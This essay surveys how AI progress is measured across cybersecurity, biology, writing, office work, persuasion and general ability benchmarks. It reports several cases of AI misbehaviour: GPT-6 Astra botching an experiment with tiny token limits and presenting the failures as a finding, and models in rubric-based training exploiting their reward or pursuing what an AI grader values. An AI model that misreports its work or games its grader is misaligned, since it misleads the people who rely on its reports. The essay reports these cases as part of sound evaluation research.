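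The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This result covers only one program, but it supports Epoch AI's view that models were already good at finding flaws and that much of the advance was in exploiting them.

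Later results make an isolated jump less likely. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend in April, so the trend would have reached its level around November. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack simulations developed by the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The frontier score rose by 0.25 a month in log-odds, within the range for recent coding and mathematics benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra still solved none of the challenges at the top level of Irregular's newer collection, FrontierCyber.

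High scores on older flaws can also mislead. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in one browser component, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about some of the old ones in training. On ExploitGym, a larger set, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. If the same limit applies to OpenAI's run, 42.4% is about two-thirds of the achievable score.

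### Spillover or targeted training?

There are signs that much of the progress in cybersecurity came from advances elsewhere. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, November 2025) reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose model, finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking contests, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and just behind the team ranked third in the world. AI systems won gold medals in mathematics and programming contests the same year. AISI later concluded from GPT-5.5's results that the newer gains in cybersecurity were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. General progress in AI would produce that pattern, but so would two developers each training their models for cybersecurity work.

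The table gives another indication by comparing the same two models across domains. It lists the CyScenarioBench result beside OpenAI's scores for both models on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.32 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.84 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 76.9% | 92.7% | 1.34 |
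| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.36 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.12 |

The cybersecurity gain was large but not exceptional, as we would expect if GPT-6 Astra were simply a much better model. It was larger than the gain on Terminal-Bench, the most closely related test in the table. Extra cyber training could explain that gap, but a difference in slopes could explain it equally well.

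Training on programming can improve a model's cybersecurity scores without improving its ability in every domain. Breaking into a system requires a model to read unfamiliar code, write its own and keep going through many failed attempts, and developers train coding agents in all three. In the experiments on transfer, mathematics training helped programming only a little. If programming training had helped cybersecurity as little, cybersecurity scores would have fallen far behind. They kept pace, so either cybersecurity shares far more skills with programming than mathematics does, or developers were also training for cybersecurity.

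Such training would be easy to set up. Even at 15.4 hours per run, a thousand copies of a network as hard as Zero Energy would allow more than 1,500 attempts a day. Most of the progress up to February 2026 probably came from better programming and better handling of long tasks, since these are enough to explain it. The jump in April is harder to explain. Mythos Preview's lead over the trend suggests that Anthropic had improved something specific to cybersecurity, but that could have been an advanced programming skill rather than hacking itself.

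### When public scores understate ability

Developers deliberately limit what their newest models will do in cybersecurity and the life sciences, which they don't do in most domains. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks but refuses a third of them at random, so it scores 40%. If its successor could solve 70% but refuses half, the score falls to 35% even though the model has improved.

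Refusals have become more common. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Benchmark tasks differ from those requests, so the figures don't show how many points a model would lose on a public test. AISI avoids refusals by testing models with their safeguards switched off, but most outside researchers can't do that.

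Developers also withhold some models from general release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, while Claude Opus 4.8, which was generally available, scored 16.6%. A record based only on generally available models would therefore have greatly understated Anthropic's progress.

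### Written tests of biology

Models overtook experts on many written biology tests within a few years. Justen reported in 2025 that leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. On the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could contribute to weapons, the best model scored 87.5% and experts scored 60.5%. Adjusted for guessing among four options, the scores are 83% and 47%.

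The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory practice, with questions about problems virologists encounter in experiments. Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the average for expert virologists, who answered questions in their own specialities. LAB-Bench, from 2024, consists of multiple-choice questions about papers, figures, DNA sequences and protocols. Biologists did better than models on most parts of it at first, but by 2025 leading models had matched experts on its questions about cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA).

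These results fit the prediction that scores on life-science exam questions would rise quickly, but none of the three tests requires hands-on laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 novices

In 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether this knowledge helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes its randomised trial as the largest public one of its kind. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together modelled the recovery of a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

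In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped novices finish, but it could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the estimate was uncertain enough that AI may have given no benefit.

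AI seems to help far more with planning lab work than with getting results. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Experts can judge on paper whether a protocol is feasible, but carrying it out also depends on judgement and manual skills that novices lack, often called tacit knowledge.

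Tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined one of the trial's tasks with colleagues from the research organisations SecureBio and RAND. Before the hands-on part, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them, which required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

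| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 31 had made a wrong choice before the hands-on work. Among those who chose correctly, 12 of 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Those who chose wrongly might not have done as well with the right materials, since people who choose correctly may also be more careful in the laboratory. Still, the new count suggests that lack of manual skill is a smaller part of the problem than it first appeared.

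The wrong choices were partly due to the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that they often gave incorrect advice, although leading models had matched experts on LAB-Bench's cloning questions. A benchmark question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas a novice may leave out something important without knowing it. The mid-2025 models handled such incomplete questions much worse than 2026 models do, and they made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial is therefore an outdated guide to current models, but only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to more completed experiments.

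### Choosing the next experiment

Newer tests measure how well models make the decisions that come up between experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench, presents 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. A model is given only the information the laboratory had at the time and must decide what to do next. Its answer is graded against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

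In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When they received a one-sentence hint, they often turned out to have the necessary knowledge, like the models that failed the car-wash question. The scores probably overstate the weakness, because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that a model passed too easily. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

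In November, OpenAI introduced a set of 100 more routine tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The tasks use raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests based on charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. High scores on those older tests may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would handle a blurred image or two measurements that disagree.

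Slow feedback makes these skills hard to train. If one attempt takes eight weeks, as the novices' work did, a laboratory bench allows about six attempts a year. Training on old records avoids the wait, because the outcome is already known and a program or another model can grade the answer at once. But a record covers only the experiment the laboratory ran. If a model proposes a better one, the record can't show that it would have worked, and training on such records could teach the model to copy the laboratory's choice.

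## Writing, advice and other work without an answer key

Short stories, career advice and plans for new products have no equivalent of old laboratory records, which at least show what a laboratory decided. Two experts may disagree about which of two versions is better. The Decoder explains that developers have no clear measure to train against in such work. Without one, it is also hard to tell slow progress from undetected progress.

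### Four substitutes for an answer key

| Substitute | What it measures | Common distortions | Can it give a speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise votes | Which of two answers people prefer | Length, formatting and charm; changing opponents | Only against a fixed opponent |
| Model judges | Which answer a language model prefers, or the mark it gives | Length; a preference for answers like its own | Only while the judge stays the same |
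| Expert rubrics | How many listed requirements an answer meets | Easy items count, unforeseen errors don't | Yes, if tasks, rubrics and grader stay the same |
| Effects on people | Changes in what people believe or do | High cost, noisy results | Yes, if researchers repeat the experiment with each new model |

On LMArena, a popular voting site, visitors read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players:

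chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

On LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of their comparisons. Style can affect the votes as much as substance. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

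A model's rating also depends on its opponents. Suppose readers prefer model X's stories to model Y's 64% of the time, and a site that keeps the average rating at 1,000 lists them at 1,050 and 950. A year later, both developers have released new versions, and readers prefer each to its predecessor 90% of the time. If readers prefer the new X to the new Y 64% of the time and the site lists only current models, the ratings are again 1,050 and 950, even though the stories have improved greatly.

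If the old versions stayed on the list, the new ones would be 382 points above them. That gap measures how consistently readers prefer the new stories, not how much better the stories are. If almost every reader dislikes a certain stock phrase, a model could win nine comparisons out of ten just by dropping it.

Ratings are easier to interpret when they include a fixed human baseline. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page describes a rating for freelance projects in which the work of human professionals is fixed at 1,000, so a model that reached 1,000 would win half of its comparisons with that work.

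Model judges are much cheaper than human judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when humans judged it, and an early Claude model's was about 25% higher. The study had too little data to confirm that the models were biased toward their own answers.

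Length bias is better established. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when told to give concise answers and 64.3% when told to give detailed ones. Changing the instructions therefore raised the log-odds of a win by 1.8, which is larger than many of the gains between model generations on coding benchmarks.

Rubrics make the grader's standards explicit. Suppose a woman asks for advice because her father has sudden chest pain. A doctor's rubric might give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance and 5 for explaining what to do while she waits, and subtract 5 for suggesting indigestion tablets first. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the tablets gets 5 of 15 points, or 33%. An answer that explains how to keep him comfortable but never mentions an ambulance gets the same score, although it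 is far more dangerous.

Some benchmarks deal with this problem by making certain errors disqualifying. According to Artificial Analysis, work on Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every item on the rubric.

### Health advice, fiction and office work

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large test of health advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped develop it. A language model uses the physicians' rubrics to grade the responses. OpenAI reported scores of 32% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 60% for o3, released eight months later.

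That is a gain of 0.14 log-odds a month, almost the same as on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is rough because HealthBench gives partial credit and SWE-bench does not. The average score also overstates the models' safety. Scores fell by about a third when only the worst of several answers to each question counted, and advice in emergencies was still unreliable.

Results for fiction depend on the readers and the model's training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of creative-writing programmes and three leading chatbots to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. A group of 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. Experts strongly preferred the human writing for quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for the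 chatbots, where 1 means no preference. Lay readers' verdicts were mixed.

After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87. This supports the data explanation, since good examples were enough to reverse their preference without an automatic check on quality. But imitating a known author for a page is much easier than planning an original novel, and the study doesn't measure how quickly standard chatbots improve. In November 2026, thezvi still called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing in *AI #196*, though that is one blogger's opinion.

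Progress in office work is easier to measure because OpenAI's GDPval compares AI with a fixed human baseline. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take professionals seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. Experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

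The gain is 1.68 in log-odds over the seven months between the two models' releases, or 0.24 a month. That is faster than on SWE-bench Verified and slower than on SWE-bench Pro. People judged the work, so a model judge's preferences can't explain the rise. But they considered style and formatting as well as correctness, and a developer could improve the first two without making the work more accurate.

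GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work hard. For example, employees often have to find out what a task is before they can start on it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval to go along with real usefulness, but consider its tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

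The rate of improvement is harder to calculate from more recent results. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, but calculating the gain in log-odds requires the scores themselves.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own jobs

Epoch AI has tried to include more of what GDPval leaves out. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had one attempt per task and no human help.

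Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The work can still earn credit on a rubric for a clear report and a working program, even though the mistake makes the main conclusion wrong. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a human designer drew a simple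 one.

A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models and reports that none of the six met the company's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Models had also failed every task in an earlier, smaller test in February, when an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job. Pass/fail grading doesn't measure improvement below the pass mark, so three failures in a year don't show a lack of progress. Epoch AI also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can already do makes the remaining results understate progress.

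The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks, as the checkability view predicts. But the comparison covers only 11 tasks from one organisation, so it is modest evidence that models score higher on checkable tasks and almost no evidence that their scores rise faster on them.

Other tests have found the same gap between partly and fully acceptable work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of 91 office tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that depended on combining several sources. A hurried grader is more likely to overlook the stronger models' errors, so careless grading probably inflates newer models' scores the most.

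### Persuasion

AI is already well above human level at some skills that have no answer key. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion by its effect on people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

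| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen their own topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

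AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, persuasion was closely correlated with the number of claims.

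The effect extended to behaviour. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The experiments used paid text conversations between strangers, so they don't show that AI would win a televised debate or change a friend's mind.

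This is good evidence that a skill can reach a high level without easy, automatic checks. It doesn't show how quickly the skill improved, because the main comparisons pool several models released at different times. Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, so there has been progress, but measuring how fast it happened would require repeating the same experiment with old and new models.

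Developers could hardly use such experiments as their main training signal. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training used 1.6 million attempts. The same number of 14-minute conversations would take 373,000 hours of participants' time, and one person's change of opinion is a very noisy reward.

### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics are a cheaper way to extend reinforcement learning to this kind of work. For each training question, an expert or a language model lists the requirements for a good answer. The model being trained writes several answers, and a judge model checks which requirements each one meets. The weighted share of requirements met is then used as a graded reward for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

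In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method by training copies of the same small model on the same medical questions, with rewards based either on rubrics or on a single overall mark from a judge model. The best rubric method scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms. The experiment isolates the effect of the reward well, but HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning to write what such graders reward.

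In September 2026, Scale Labs reported that a model in rubric-based training can learn to exploit its reward, so that the judge's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. For example, a rubric for business plans might give points for discussing risks, and the model could learn to add the same vague paragraph about risks to every plan. Scale Labs says a simple change reduces the problem. The change was inspired by dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

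AI has improved at some work that lacks an answer key. Human experts saw rapid improvement on GDPval, and AI-written mathematical proofs improved once DeepSeek had trained a model to grade them. The result for proofs may not carry over to work like business plans, because a proof is either valid or not, which makes a grader's mistakes easier to find.

Pessimists can point to Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made false claims. Rewarding a model for changing minds could therefore teach it to make more claims instead of truer ones. Replacing the audience with an AI judge may not help. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the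 user wanted, though this is a reviewer's impression and not an experimental result.

Both sides could be right about different stages of training. Training on a rubric can improve a weak model a lot, because the model's answers miss obvious requirements that any competent grader would notice. Once the model meets nearly all of these requirements, further reward comes increasingly from the grader's mistakes. Rapid early gains on rubric benchmarks therefore probably reflect real improvement, but they are a poor basis for predicting further gains in quality.

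The best check is a judge who played no part in the training, such as the jury of a short-story contest or the editors of a law review, both of which Epoch AI mentions. If a model's rubric scores kept rising while its stories and articles did no better with such judges, it would be learning to produce what its grader scores highly.

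## Are the domains converging or drifting apart?

AI has overtaken people on short desktop tasks, while household robots still fail at most chores. Whether the domains as a whole are converging depends on what has to become more equal. The word has at least three meanings:

- **Speed:** the slower domains start to improve faster than the leading ones.
- **Level:** the scores or time horizons themselves move closer together.
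- **Distance from people:** AI ends up about equally far above or below human performance in every domain.

Suppose the time horizon is 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use. The table shows both horizons two years later if each doubles every four months, and if computer use doubles every three months instead.

| | Now | Equal doubling times | Computer use faster |
|---|---|---|---|
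| Software | 100 minutes | 6,400 minutes | 6,400 minutes |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 128 minutes | 512 minutes |
| Ratio | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Difference | 98 minutes | 6,272 minutes | 5,888 minutes |
| Computer use is behind by | 23 months | 23 months | 15 months |

If both domains have the same doubling time, the ratio and the delay between them stay constant, but the difference in minutes grows 64-fold. Even if computer use improves faster, the difference grows 60-fold. A plot of minutes on a linear scale will therefore show divergence in both cases.

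Percentage scores have the opposite bias because they can't exceed 100%. If two domains at 90% and 50% each gain 2.0 in log-odds, they reach 98.5% and 88.1%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to about 10, even though both domains improved equally in log-odds.

### Measuring jaggedness

Jaggedness usually refers to how AI's abilities differ from people's. *The Shape of AI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, says that its author and his colleagues coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe how AI does some work very well and other work very badly, with little relation to how hard people find it.

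Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. Their worked example uses two tests and two Google models, with the distance from the human average in brackets.

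| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (+1.99) | 14.25 (+2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (+0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tests, the index is half the distance between the two bracketed figures. It fell by about 0.6, which Morris and colleagues describe as the model becoming smoother. They offer this to illustrate the method, and two tests can't establish a trend.

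Much of the fall would have happened with any model that got close to full marks. A perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with no errors would have an index of 0.47. The index fell even though Gemini 3 Pro reduced its predecessor's errors by about the same proportion, 58%, on both tests. In log-odds, however, the gain was larger on ARC-AGI-1 (1.46, against 0.95 on the AIME), so performance on ARC-AGI-1 probably did catch up somewhat.

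The comparison also depends on which people are tested. The human AIME scores come from strong students, while the ARC-AGI-1 scores represent a broader population. Ordinary adults would solve very few AIME problems, so compared with them, both models would be further ahead in mathematics and their abilities would look more uneven.

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". Human abilities are uneven too. Most people can recognise hundreds of faces but can't multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads. We don't call this jagged because we use human abilities as the standard of comparison. A model can therefore have an index of zero and still be worse than people, if it scores one standard deviation below them on every task. A model that scores 2.5 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 0.5 above them in vision has an index of 1.0, even though it is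 better than people at both.

### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people across a wider range of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapts the tests psychologists use for each, and gives each ability equal weight. The table converts the results to percentages of full marks.

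| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities. GPT-5 gained an average of 43 points on those four and 22 on the other six, so the weakest abilities improved faster. Yet the ten scores moved slightly apart, with their standard deviation rising from 27 to 31 points, because two abilities reached 100 while the storage of new long-term memories stayed at zero.

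The tests also measure ability only up to the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 can't score more than 100 in mathematics, however much better than that adult it is, so progress beyond that level would not show up as divergence.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He rescored the GPT-4 and GPT-5 profiles with a family of averages that give more and more weight to the weakest abilities. GPT-4 got 7% and GPT-5 got 24%, with the GPT-5 score based on a slightly earlier ordinary average of 58%. This score rose more than threefold while the ordinary average roughly doubled, which suggests that GPT-5 is better balanced than GPT-4.

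However, the exact numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of what to substitute for zero scores. One of the averages is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would make the whole average zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth. If he had used one thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 32% instead of 16%.

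### Did the general factor break up?

If models are specialising, their scores on different tests should become less correlated. David Krakauer looked for this change in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026). He grouped models by release date and used principal component analysis to find how much of the variation in each group's scores a single number per model could explain. The results below are for the MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval tests.

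| Release period | Models | Average correlation between tests | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that they added a second dimension, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a broad range of knowledge.

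Four models are far too few to support this. If four models had random scores on four unrelated tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variation on average, so 64% is close to what chance would produce. Krakauer says in an appendix that he could not run his significance test on this group.

The share can also fall simply because models are closer together in ability. Suppose every test score equals a model's general ability plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between any two tests is

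15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.90

and the first component of four tests explains 92.5% of the variation. If abilities have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation drops to 0.50 and the share to 62.5%. These figures almost match Krakauer's, although there is only one ability in the example and no specialisation.

Saturation has the same effect. Near a test's ceiling, the real differences between models' scores shrink, and random error accounts for more of the remaining variation. Leading models had passed 90% on both GSM8K and HumanEval by June 2024.

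Krakauer's comparison of the first two periods is more reliable. It adds GPQA Diamond as a fifth test and includes seven models in each period. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. This decline can't be due to reasoning models, since it happened before most of them existed. Krakauer attributes it to developers choosing different designs and training some models more heavily on code. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, so saturation may have contributed.

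When Krakauer added models one at a time and kept all the earlier ones, the share on the original four tests never fell below 90%. But the old, weak models keep the correlations high, so this doesn't prove the general factor is as strong as ever. After removing the general improvement over time, he found a share of 77% across 19 models on the five tests and no statistically significant second factor.

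Even a clear fall would not show that domains are drifting apart. Krakauer's method, like the correlations between benchmarks, can detect models becoming less alike, but his result would not change if one domain lagged in every model.

### Four abilities instead of one

The Epoch Capabilities Index assigns each model a single ability, which makes it hard to place people on the same scale. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. In September 2026, researchers published a version of the index with four abilities per model. They also included several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as if they were models. The expected score on a benchmark is

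g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)))

where g is the score from guessing, D is the benchmark's difficulty, each C is one of the four abilities, and each a is how much that ability counts on the benchmark. The statistical procedure found the four abilities from the scores, and the researchers named them afterwards.

| Ability | Benchmarks that depend on it most | Leading models in August 2026 |
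|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody had tested them |

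If recent trends continue, models will surpass committees of experts in agentic work by mid-2027 and the best individual people in fluid intelligence by mid-2028. AI would then be ahead of people on all three measured abilities, though by different margins. The lead in science is less impressive than it looks. Specialists scored 43% on WMDP's chemistry questions and the best model scored 81%, but a test on which specialists score so low probably measures broad recall more than the ability to do research.

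These results are based on very little data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many sets of ability estimates fit the data equally well, and repeated runs produced different ones.

The researchers had to add two assumptions before the runs agreed on what the four abilities were. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and they assumed that each new model in a series is probably better than the last, with a larger expected improvement when more time has passed. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs leading models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

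The assumption that new models improve makes convergence especially hard to judge. When a recent model has few scores, the missing ones are assumed to show progress, so a domain that had stalled could appear to keep up. The forecasts also predate GPT-6 Astra, which set new records on abstract puzzles days later.

### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a good place to look for convergence because their creators chose tasks that people could do and AI couldn't. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The creators reported a best score of 3.0% in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI listed scores of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra and between 89.2% and 92.5% for four other models, three of them from Anthropic.

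The rise to 95.0% is a gain of 6.4 in log-odds over 16 months, or 0.40 a month, which is within the range for recent coding and mathematics benchmarks. A weakness that seemed fundamental disappeared about as fast as models advanced in their strongest domains. As with SimpleBench, part of the rise may reflect how the creators chose the puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while the best model scored 0.37%.

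The scoring makes low scores look worse than they would under a simple pass mark. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the human standard. The model's score on a level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. A model that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%, and a model that needs twice as many scores 25%. This penalises trial and error, but it also means that scores can shoot up once a model becomes moderately efficient.

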